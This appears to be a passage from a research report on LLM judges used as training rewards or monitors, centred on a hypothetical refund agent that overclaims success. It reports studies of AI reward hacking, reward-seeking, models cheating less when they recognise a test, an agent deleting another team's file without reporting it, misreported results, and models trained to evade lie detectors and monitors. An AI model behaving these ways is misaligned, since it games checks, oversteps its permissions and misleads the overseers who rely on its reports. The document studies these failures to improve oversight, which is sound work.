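In all these cases the agent learned a particular behaviour that scored well. Reinforcement learning might also teach a more general strategy, which is to work out what the grader rewards and do that. OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research studied this possibility in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026). The paper begins with an older example, in which a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the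 right instead of looking for the coin, and nobody could have noticed the difference while the coin stayed there.

Reward-seeking is hard to measure for the same reason. An agent that pursues a good grade behaves just like one that pursues the intended goal, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. If the judge in the refund example checked the billing system every time, both kinds of agent would process refunds properly.

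To separate them, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader through synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented documents so that it treats their content as fact. The models were taught that the grader rewarded behavior that conflicted with what users or developers wanted. The researchers then measured how often each model did what it had been taught the grader rewarded, and how often it did what the user or developer wanted.

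*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applied the method to four versions of o3, saved from early to late in a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Following the grader reliably earns reward under almost any reward function, so a model might learn it as a general habit. If so, later versions should respond more strongly to beliefs about the grader. Apollo Research says the result shows that production reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking.

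A second test used a version of gpt-oss-120b that the researchers had trained to hack its rewards. Apollo Research reports that this version's behaviour shifted toward the grader's supposed preference by 86 per cent on average, compared with 33 per cent for the unmodified model. The measure therefore rises with training that should raise it, which makes the o3 result more credible. The unmodified model's shift also shows that a model can be sensitive to the grader without being trained to hack its rewards.

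Earlier work on the same o3 run had found that the model reasoned more and more about graders and evaluations, which the researchers call metagaming. OpenAI says that by the end of the run this reasoning was sometimes so elaborate that it was hard to tell whether the model thought it was in training. The reasoning could also be wrong. A model might correctly recognise a safety test in which it should refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that the test rewarded obedience.

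The o3 run is more relevant to commercial practice than experiments on models with a few billion parameters. But it is only one run, of a model that newer ones have long since surpassed, and the versions studied lacked the safety training that the released o3 had. The study also covers graders in general, including programs that check answers, so it does not show that language-model judges are especially likely to cause reward-seeking.

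If an agent trained on a proxy success rate learned to seek reward, passing a test would be less reassuring than usual. An agent with a bad habit will show it wherever the habit applies, but a reward-seeking agent may behave well when it expects a careful check and differently when it expects a careless one. Its failures would then be concentrated in the cases the judge cannot assess properly.

### How often current models cheat

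Visible misbehaviour has become less common in the newest models. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reported in the headline that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The finding comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety tests launched by the AI security company Gray Swan on 1 December 2026. Its reward-hacking test measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has tested 20 models and keeps the scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them.

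*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results and describes the method. The scenarios come from 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
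| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion.

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are too large to be due to chance. Smaller differences may be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. The comparison between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 suggests that one company's models have really improved. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. Its figures are better evidence than a developer's report on its own model.

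A low rate in these scenarios does not mean a low rate everywhere. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found rates between 0 and 13.9 per cent for 13 models on tasks that offered natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step.

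An agent's instructions and teammates also affect how often it cheats. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents built on six frontier models that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, before they could see any teammate's work, 33 per cent cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent did, so an agent that seldom cheats when working alone can still cheat often in a team.

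The counting method also affects the rate. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR describes its search for cheating by o3. On one set of tasks, it first inspected runs with suspiciously high scores. It then read every run in the three task families where it had found cheating, and found far more, because many attempts to cheat had failed. On tasks scored only as pass or fail, high scores could not be used to identify suspicious runs, so METR had another model flag them. Both screening methods produced many false alarms.

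Some models may also cheat less because they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the earlier Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent.

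Across a set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 per cent, although the two are level in Gray Swan's test. In some of the runs where Fable 5.2 cheated, it misreported numbers in its own code, so the solution looked legitimate at first reading. peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. The blogger did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. It is a reason to doubt that a low score on a recognisable test carries over to ordinary work, but it does not show whether Gray Swan's scenarios are recognisable.

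Gray Swan's result also differs from those of the training experiments because it comes from finished models. The models' developers may have reduced cheating by repairing their graders, by penalising the cheats they caught or by other means. The rates do not show which methods they used, or what would happen if a team trained one of these models further on a biased judge.

The test's definition of cheating is narrower than reward hacking. It covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. An agent that praises its own work or agrees with a mistaken user may do none of these. Gray Swan has a separate benchmark for sycophancy, on which Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0 per cent.

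## Using the proxy only as a monitor

A judge that misestimates the success rate can still show when that rate changes. If it consistently passes 20 per cent of failed episodes and fails 10 per cent of successful ones, a ten-point fall in the true success rate lowers its pass rate by seven points, which a team monitoring the score could notice.

The refund judge can serve as an alarm in this way. It passes 64 per cent of the agent's episodes, although the true success rate is 56 per cent. Suppose a software update breaks part of the payment system and halves the success rate of honest and overclaiming episodes alike. True success drops to 28 per cent and the pass rate to about 39, a fall of 25 points that would be hard to miss. The same judge did badly as a reward. Ten rounds of retraining on the episodes it passed raised the pass rate by 12 points, while true success fell by 12.

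The judge's average error depends on how often the agent overclaims. While nothing rewards overclaiming, it has no particular reason to become more common, so the error stays roughly the same. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that the same error on every output would be harmless even in training, because the judge would still rank the outputs correctly. Real judges overrate some outputs more than others, so their average error stays steady only while the mix of outputs does. Training on the score shifts that mix toward the outputs they overrate most.

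Keeping the score out of training removes this cause of drift, but others remain. The shop's customers may start asking for harder refunds, or the company that supplies the judge's model may update it. The judge's bias can also change when the team switches agents. In AgentRewardBench, the GPT-4o judge overstated some agents' success much more than others', so a team that replaced a better agent with a worse one could have seen the pass rate rise.

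### What to record and when to look

A pass rate is hard to interpret without a record of what produced it. For each episode, the refund team should keep the transcript, the verdict, the judge's stated reason, the kind of task, and the versions of both agent and judge. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) adds the judge's budget to this list, such as how much text it can read and how many tool calls it can make. Without a record of the budget, the team could mistake the effect of a more thorough judge for a change in the agent.

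The team also needs something to compare the pass rate with. It can look up a random sample of passed episodes in the billing system and record what share were false passes. Quinn and colleagues treat the false-pass rate, the share of failures that a judge passes, as a direct measure of how far the judge has come to reward form over outcome. The team can also store a few hundred old episodes and have the judge rescore them every week. Because the episodes stay the same, any change in their scores means the judge has changed.

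Another useful check is to plant failures, for instance by running test episodes in which the payment system rejects every refund. Wahi describes a related check, a test item whose official answer is deliberately wrong. An agent that gives that answer may have seen the answer key, though Wahi treats this as a reason to investigate, not proof of cheating.

These changes should send a person to the transcripts:

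| Change in the log | Possible explanation | What to examine |
|---|---|---|
| The pass rate drops suddenly | Broken tool, harder tasks or changed judge | Failed episodes and the stored set |
| The pass rate rises but confirmed refunds do not | More false passes | Newly passed episodes, checked in the billing system |
| Two judges drift apart | Outputs that suit one judge's bias | Episodes on which they disagree |
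| A phrase or format spreads among passed episodes | A habit the judge may overrate | Early and recent passes side by side |
| The judge passes a planted failure | Blind spot or faulty test | The whole episode |

Some of the daily variation in the pass rate is chance. With a pass rate of 64 per cent and 200 episodes a day, two days will differ by more than nine points about one time in twenty even if nothing has changed. Detecting smaller changes requires more episodes a day or a comparison over more days.

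*Qualixar OS* (2026) presents agent-coordination software that automates several of these checks. The software warns when the gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy exceeds 0.15 over the last 50 evaluations. It also looks for judge scores that rise more than 1.5 times as fast as its reward model predicts, disagreement between judges, and designs that converge on a few forms that judges score highly. These thresholds are this system's defaults, so another team would have to set its own. At its medium risk level, the software switches to a different judge model. A team that does this should also keep the old judge running, or it will lose the comparison that produced the warning.

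A monitor with a constant bias still misses some problems. A fault that was there on the first day is part of the baseline, so it never triggers an alert. The refund judge, for example, would keep counting its usual share of overclaims as successes. The monitor also can't detect one kind of pass replacing another. If the agent started approving refunds that company policy forbids, and the judge passed those too, the measured success rate would stay the same.

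Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of a key part of the monitoring Anthropic uses during reinforcement learning. This part detected about 90 per cent of a set of realistic reward hacks. The hacks it did not reliably detect included one in which the model states a wrong answer so confidently that a grader accepts it, which is close to what the refund agent does when it overclaims.

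### How selection brings the pressure back

Suppose the refund team keeps the judge out of training but uses its pass rate to choose among 16 versions of the agent. All 16 have the same true pass rate of 60 per cent, and the team tests each on 200 episodes. The standard error of each result is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points.

The highest of 16 equally good results lies on average 1.77 standard errors above the true value (Hu and Tang, 2026, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*). A winner with a true pass rate of about 60 per cent will therefore show about 66 per cent, but would average about 60 on 200 fresh episodes.

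*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) compared the best prompt tried with the prompt returned in each of 12 runs of a prompt optimiser on a toxicity test. The best prompt tried seemed to be better by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the difference was −0.001 after correcting for having picked the best of 5 to 17 noisy results.

The error grows when a team reuses the same test. Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and keep any rewrite that scored better, then measured real accuracy on 600 items not used to choose rewrites. When 16 items were used to choose, the final scores overstated accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On one task, sorting bank customers' questions by topic, scores on the 16 items rose by 12.5 points while real accuracy fell slightly.

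GEPA, a published prompt optimiser, had the same problem. When Hu and Tang started it from a program it had already improved and gave it 16 items to select on, it reported gains of 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

Fixed rules scored the answers in these experiments, so the inflation came from chance rather than a biased judge. A judge's bias adds a problem that larger tests make worse. Suppose the refund team's versions overclaim in between 10 and 30 per cent of episodes but are otherwise alike. As overclaiming increases, the pass rate rises from 62 to 66 per cent, while the true success rate falls from 58 to 54 per cent. With 200 episodes per version, chance often determines which version scores highest. With 5,000, the standard error of each pass rate is only 0.7 points, so the team will almost always pick one of the versions that overclaim most.

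Wahi reports that in a production system, one prompt change raised the share of explanations that a judge accepted from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, because the new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system identified defects no more precisely than before. The model's weights had not changed, and a person reading the new prompt could have seen the wording, though not necessarily its effect on the judge.

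Choosing a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, can go wrong in the same way. In *RecurSE* (2026), which trains language models as judges, selecting only by validation accuracy picked a late, over-optimised checkpoint. Across four other tests, it scored an average of 5.41 points below the best available checkpoint, and on two of them it did worse than the model had before training. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) had language models write programs for graphics chips and kept each program that beat the previous best. About 30 per cent of these improvements did not carry over to a configuration the search had never used. The study attributes this to selection alone, with no intent to cheat.

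A judge that looks adequate on average can also be a weak selector. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a judge whose scores correlated with the reference at 0.47. Using it to choose the best candidate captured only 21 per cent of the possible gain.

Occasional selection is still much weaker than training. Picking the top scorer of 16 makes any one version at most 16 times as likely to be chosen as in a random draw, whereas a training run uses hundreds of scores at every step. But the effects of selection accumulate when each winner becomes the starting point for the next 16. Even a small shift can do harm if it favours outputs the judge overrates. In a three-output example of Wahi's, a shift with a KL divergence of 0.013 raised the share of the one overrated output from 33 to 40 per cent, while a larger shift of 0.280 lowered it to 15 per cent.

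The simplest protection against luck is to score the chosen version again on episodes that have never influenced a decision. Hu and Tang found that comparing the first and latest instructions on 64 fresh items removed the average bias in the reported gain. The typical error of a single estimate fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, but that is still too large to confirm a small improvement.

Fresh episodes don't correct a judge's bias, so the team needs a different kind of evidence. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* recommends a separate judge for final reporting, along with checks against verifiable cases or human review. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) goes further and argues that fixed, mechanical checks should control which changes a system accepts, with the judge's verdict as one input among several. In the refund case, the team could choose between versions based on confirmed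 refunds in a test copy of the billing system and use the judge only to find transcripts worth reading.

### Testing a model and training it to pass

MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, argues that selection differs in kind from training, even if selection is also a form of pressure. The post is about tests for misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, but the reasoning applies to any imperfect test.

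MacDermott imagines a developer whose training ideas produce an aligned model 10 per cent of the time. A test passes 90 per cent of aligned models and fails 90 per cent of misaligned ones, but a very small change to a misaligned model would let it pass. If the developer trains each model and throws away those that fail, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a model which passes is aligned:

(10 : 90) × (90 : 10) = 1 : 1, or 50 per cent.

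If the developer instead adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective, MacDermott expects the chance to stay near 10 per cent, because training would mostly turn misaligned models that fail into misaligned models that pass. This second figure is a judgement about how training behaves, not a proven result.

The post illustrates the difference with an analogy. Alice and Bob each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, while Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize. Alice finds someone who speaks French, but Bob gets the first passer-by with a translation app.

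The advantage depends on being able to discard models. In this example only 18 per cent of models pass, so the developer would have to train between five and six on average to get one that does. One commenter on the post notes that the developer's ideas may succeed or fail together, in which case retrying helps little. MacDermott concedes that if only 1 per cent of models were aligned and the test doubled the odds, a model that passed would have a 2 per cent chance of being aligned. Developers also use earlier scores to decide what to try next, so they can overfit to a validation test, although MacDermott thinks this is a much smaller problem in practice than training on it.

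Another commenter objects that nothing is special about the mix of models that training happens to produce without the test. The general form of the calculation supports this objection:

odds of a good model after a pass = odds before the test × (pass rate of good models / pass rate of bad models).

Training on the test usually makes the last ratio smaller, but it may also produce more good models. If it raised the share of aligned models from 10 to 60 per cent and left the test useless, the developer would end up with 60 per cent instead of the 50 per cent from holding the test back. If it raised the share only to 30 per cent, holding the test back would have been better. Training on a proxy is therefore most attractive when the developer can do only one training run, or early on, while the model is still too weak to pass without acquiring the quality the test is meant to detect. The experiments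 with a gold scorer fit this, since true quality usually rose for a while before it fell.

### The dispute over training on monitors

Common training methods already use proxies as rewards. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) gives as examples RLHF and two methods in which a model judges outputs against written principles, Anthropic's Constitutional AI and OpenAI's deliberative alignment. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The post quotes the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who sees no fundamental reason to allow training on a model's behaviour but never on its internal activity. In his view, the important question is which proxies are safe to use, and experiments have to settle it.

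Training against a monitor can hide a behaviour instead of removing it. Bronson Schoen, in a reply to Nanda that the post also quotes, therefore considers it essential to keep a detector out of training. A developer who trains on behaviour can still look for problems in the chain of thought, then in the model's internal activity. If the developer trains on the internal activity as well, a clean result there is no longer good evidence that the problem is gone. Schoen also complains that developers tend to assume a method is safe until someone proves otherwise. Nanda answers that there are many ways to examine a model's internals, and that one may keep working after another has failed.

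The post argues for training on some proxies, perhaps many, and reserving others for evaluation, though it accepts that a proxy reveals much less once a model has trained on it. Part of its evidence is an experiment in which the research group FAR trained models against lie detectors. The models lied more than 85 per cent of the time when they were trained with reinforcement learning and the detector caught fewer than about 70 per cent of lies. They lied less than 25 per cent of the time when the detector caught more than about 80 per cent, when a strong KL penalty kept them close to an honest starting model, or when the researchers used DPO.

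John Wentworth, an alignment researcher the post discusses, objects even to RLHF because it rewards bad behaviour that looks good. His position is consistent, but it would rule out most current training. People who disagree about much else support the narrower claim that a developer should always keep some good measure in reserve. The post's author agrees that this is valuable, but thinks it may sometimes be worth using evaluation signals that resemble the training signals if this removes much more bad behaviour.

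### An experiment with monitors during training

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested what happens when a monitor does affect the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on three tasks with exploitable rewards. When coding, the model could interfere with the tests. When answering medical questions, it received partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. When writing short biographies, it could score well by inventing detail. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times.

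On the coding task, the researchers penalised the model whenever a monitor flagged its output. The monitor was either a large language model or a probe that read the trained model's internal activity. Most runs still ended in reward hacking. The four language-model judges performed about equally well on a fixed test before training, but differently once training began. Models trained with GLM 5.1 as the monitor solved 19.4 per cent of problems afterwards, compared with 12.7 per cent for those trained with Qwen3 235B, an older judge.

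Random errors did much less damage than systematic ones. Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Monitors with 70 or 90 per cent accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. With the 90 per cent monitor, the expected reward was 0.8 for cheating and about 1.25 for an honest attempt. The model couldn't raise the reward for cheating because the monitor's mistakes had no pattern it could exploit.

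Small or infrequent penalties did not stop the hacking. Large ones suppressed it better but gave the model more reason to fool the monitor instead of doing the task. Leaving flagged outputs out of training was milder than penalising them, and when the monitor was the probe, it avoided changes in the model's internal activity that would have made the probe less reliable. But it did not stop the hacking on the coding task.

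Easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. All the unmonitored runs on hard coding problems ended in hacking, compared with 60 per cent of those on easy ones, probably because the model could earn more reward honestly when the problems were easy.

Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned to the other two tasks, combining easier problems, monitors that flagged more outputs and a more capable judge. On the medical task, the improved judge cut wrongful agreement by 23.2 points compared with no monitor, with no loss of performance. On the biographies, where the original judge had not helped at all, the improved one reduced hacking by 86.2 points, while the improved probe reduced it by only about 9.

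These results weaken the case for always keeping a monitor out of the reward. They also show that a held-out judge may be less independent than it seems. In three of the coding runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43 per cent, and that of three judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34 per cent. If a team trains on one language model's verdicts and monitors with another's, both models could be wrong about the same episodes, so the refund team's billing records would make a better held-out check than a second judge.

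The study used one small model that answered without writing out its reasoning, and the researchers knew the loopholes in advance. They also had correct labels to measure success against, which a team facing an unknown bias would lack. They conclude that monitoring does not replace careful design of the training tasks.

### What laboratories do

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* gives the most detailed published account of monitoring-only use. The company says it does not train directly against its monitors for reinforcement learning, its alignment audits or its monitoring of deployed models. It compares these measures to the test set in ordinary machine learning. When one of them reveals a problem, Anthropic builds a separate, fixed evaluation that reproduces the problem and uses that evaluation to develop a remedy. The training data for the remedy comes from a third source, separate from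 both the original measure and the new evaluation.

Anthropic acknowledges that findings from its monitors influence training. After early internal use of Mythos Preview revealed problems such as the model giving itself more access than it should have, Anthropic added training tasks that penalised this behaviour. It says it designed these tasks to differ from its evaluations and did not adjust them to improve evaluation results. This approach puts less optimisation pressure on the monitor than using its score as a reward would, because people first look for the cause of a problem and the model never receives the score.

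Monitoring and training are not completely separate at Anthropic. The company uses the same monitoring tools to filter data for supervised fine-tuning, and filtering also selects what a model learns. It also disclosed that a technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to the model's chain of thought in about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

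Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to monitor them. The company modified the classifier so that the model would have no incentive to evade it.

The documented practice is to keep particular monitors and audits out of training while other judges supply the reward. Anthropic's account of the technical error mentions preference models among the code that calculates rewards, so the company trains on some automated judgements and holds others back. The original version of OpenAI's deliberative alignment makes a similar division within a single episode, where a judge scores the answer for reinforcement learning but does not see the chain of thought. Rubric graders and reward models are standard sources of reward for tasks that a program cannot check. It is unknown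 how many teams use a success judge only as a monitor.

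## Validating a proxy against human judgement

To measure how often a judge gives false passes, a team has to compare the judge's verdicts with those of people who have verified what happened, for instance by looking up each refund in the billing system or checking a research report's sources.

### Choosing what to label

People who label episodes should not know the judge's verdict or which version of the agent they are looking at, since either could sway them. For example, in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) checked a judge's harm scores by rating 150 answers themselves without knowing the model, the training step or the judge's score. The answers came from a study in which they used GRPO to train 11 language models to advise simulated users and talk politics with them. The reward came from a language model that predicted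 how satisfied each user would be, while the judge, GPT-4.1 mini, scored how harmful the answers were. For each researcher in turn, they compared that researcher's ratings and the judge's scores with the average of the other two researchers' ratings.

The judge scored 0.786 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and the held-out researchers scored 0.807. The judge therefore agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with one another. But on two of the three tasks, it rated answers as less harmful on average than the researchers did. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore use it to track how harmfulness changes during training, not to measure how harmful the answers are. As with a pass rate used as a monitor, this works only while the judge's error stays constant.

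Raw agreement needs a correction for luck. The refund judge agrees with the billing records on 92 per cent of episodes, but two verdicts that say "success" 64 and 56 per cent of the time would agree on about 52 per cent by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure for pass/fail verdicts, is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the judge fills:

(0.92 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.83.

A judge that marked every episode as a failure would have a kappa of zero, however rare success was. But kappa counts false passes and false failures equally, and the judge that did so much damage as a reward still had a high kappa of 0.83. The team also needs the false-pass rate, with a confidence interval.

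If the judge passes 10 of 100 failed episodes, its estimated false-pass rate is 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent Wilson interval of roughly 5.5 to 17.4 per cent. Since 44 per cent of the refund agent's episodes fail, people would need to label about 230 randomly chosen episodes to find 100 failures.

An overall false-pass rate can also hide the problem, as it does for the refund judge, whose false passes are all overclaims. The team should measure the rate separately for each behaviour that the judge might favour, such as confident endings, self-praise or length.

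Random sampling is a poor way to measure a judge's false-pass rate for a rare behaviour. A behaviour that occurs in 2 per cent of episodes appears about 10 times in a random sample of 500. If six of those ten episodes failed and the judge caught all six, its false-pass rate for the behaviour could still be as high as 39 per cent. A better plan is to search the transcripts for the behaviour, using keywords or a simple classifier, and label perhaps 100 failures that show it. The random sample is still needed to estimate how common each behaviour is and to find biases the team hasn't thought to search for. When the team combines the two samples, it has to weight each behaviour by its share of ordinary episodes, or the ones it searched for will count too much.

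If 20 labelled episodes involve the same type of refund, they may all succeed or fail for the same reason, and an interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points, and accounted for this kind of dependence by resampling whole papers 10,000 times. The refund team could similarly resample whole types of refund.

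### Correcting the measured rate

Once a team knows how often the judge errs in each direction, it can work back from the pass rate to the true success rate. Two quantities are needed. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge passes, which is the same as recall. Specificity is the share of failures that the judge fails, or one minus the false-pass rate. Then

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

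The formula is the equation for the proxy success rate from the start of this report, solved for the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it. Rogan and Gladen published the method in an epidemiology journal in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test.

The refund judge passes every success, so its sensitivity is 1. It correctly fails 36 of every 44 failures, so its specificity is 0.818. An observed pass rate of 64 per cent therefore becomes

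(0.64 + 0.818 − 1) / (1 + 0.818 − 1) = 0.458 / 0.818 = 0.56,

which is the true success rate.

In practice the team estimates sensitivity and specificity from labels, and errors in those estimates carry through to the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + t² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

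Here p is the observed pass rate over n judged episodes, t is the corrected rate, q₀ is specificity estimated from m₀ labelled failures, and q₁ is sensitivity estimated from m₁ labelled successes. Judging costs little, so n can be large enough to make the first term negligible. The other two terms shrink only with more human labels. Dividing by the square of q₀ + q₁ − 1 makes the corrected rate very uncertain when the judge is barely better than chance.

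With 200 random labels and a very large number of judged episodes, the refund team could estimate its success rate to within about 4 percentage points either way. Averaging the 200 labels and ignoring the judge would give a margin of about 7 points. The judge in Lee and colleagues' running example is worse, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. At a true success rate of 50 per cent, correcting its scores with 200 labels leaves a margin of about 9 points, so the labels alone would be more accurate.

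Lee and colleagues work out the condition a judge must meet to be worth using. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85 per cent before the corrected estimate can improve on the plain average of the same number of labels. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons met the condition, but GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

Too few labels of one kind can make the formula useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated how often language models recommend items that a catalogue does not contain. For one catalogue, it estimated specificity from only three labelled examples of missing items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

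### How training invalidates the correction

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the agent's success rate changes, provided the judge passes the same share of successes and the same share of failures as before. They defend this assumption by arguing that teams use the same judge and instructions throughout. But the judge's false-pass rate can still change if the agent fails in different ways.

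The refund example shows both cases. The table's second row uses the sensitivity and specificity the team measured at the start. The third row corrects honest and overclaiming episodes separately, then combines them in their current proportions.

| | Start | After a payment fault | After 5 rounds of training | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed pass rate | 64% | 39% | 70% | 76% |
| Corrected overall | 56% | 25% | 64% | 71% |
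| Corrected by behaviour | 56% | 28% | 50% | 44% |
| True success rate | 56% | 28% | 50% | 44% |

When a fault in the payment system halves the success rate, the original correction is off by only three points, because the agent still overclaims as often as before. But by the tenth round of training on the judge's passes, most failures are overclaims, specificity has dropped from 0.82 to 0.42, and the same correction estimates a success rate of 71 per cent when the true rate is 44. Kappa has also fallen from 0.83 to about 0.39, which the team cannot detect from its original labels.

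Correcting by behaviour stays exact in this example because the judge's error rates for each kind of episode are fixed. Lee and colleagues mention a similar extension, in which the judge's errors may depend on features such as length. This kind of correction fails if the team has missed the relevant feature or if the agent gets better at the behaviour. If the agent learned to overclaim so convincingly that the judge passed every overclaim, the corrected success rate would be 93 per cent after ten rounds. New human labels on the current agent's episodes would expose either problem. Even 100 labels would give an estimate of true success of around 44 per cent, give or take 10 points.

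Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same weakness when comparing different models. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology exam questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges' raw scores put it behind by 12.7 and 11.5 points. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened the gap to 33.0 and 21.8 points. The confidence intervals excluded zero, so the wrong ranking looked statistically significant. Both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's.

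Labelling each model's answers separately helped, but the usual formula then gave intervals too wide to use. Another method, PPI++, starts from the success rate among the labelled answers and adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's pass rate on all answers and its pass rate on the labelled ones. The fraction is smaller when the judge is worse. PPI++ put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 5. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals, and weakening the conclusion when they differ between models. The study did not follow one model through training, but an agent that has learned to produce answers the judge passes may differ from its earlier version as much as Gemma differs from Qwen.

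Monitoring and training therefore require different validation of the judge. To monitor an agent, a team needs to know the judge's average error on the agent's current outputs, and errors in opposite directions can cancel. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made eight mistakes in one direction and sixteen in the other, which together shifted the estimated rate by only four points. If its scores had been used as rewards, all 24 mistakes would have mattered, because each would have taught the agent something wrong about a particular output. Training also requires the judge to score good outputs above bad ones among those the agent has not yet learned to produce, which no sample of current outputs can establish.

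Eshuijs and colleagues validated the judge that measured harm, but they compared the judge that supplied the reward only with a second language model, and the two agreed poorly.

### What predicts success in training

The most reliable way to test a judge as a reward is to train an agent on it and have people assess the result. That is expensive, so researchers have looked for measurements that predict the outcome. The usual choice is accuracy on a fixed set of labelled outputs, but in Liu and colleagues' experiment, two judges with almost the same agreement score produced opposite results.

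How well a judge's accuracy predicts results depends on how the team uses the judge. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models could pick the one good answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, scores on this test correlated at 0.87 with results when the same models chose the best of 16 answers. In PPO training with 17 reward models, the test identified only the weakest. Those that scored between about 50 and 68 per cent trained roughly equally good agents.

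The exceptions were reward models built on a different base model from the agent's or trained on different kinds of prompt. Some of these had top scores on the test but barely improved the agent. A reward model closely related to the agent may therefore train it better, even though it is also more likely to miss the same errors the agent does. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

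In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained nine versions of Llama 3.1 8B with DPO, each on pairs chosen by a different reward model. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes on them without knowing which model they were rating. Five versions beat the original Llama and four did slightly worse. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated version.

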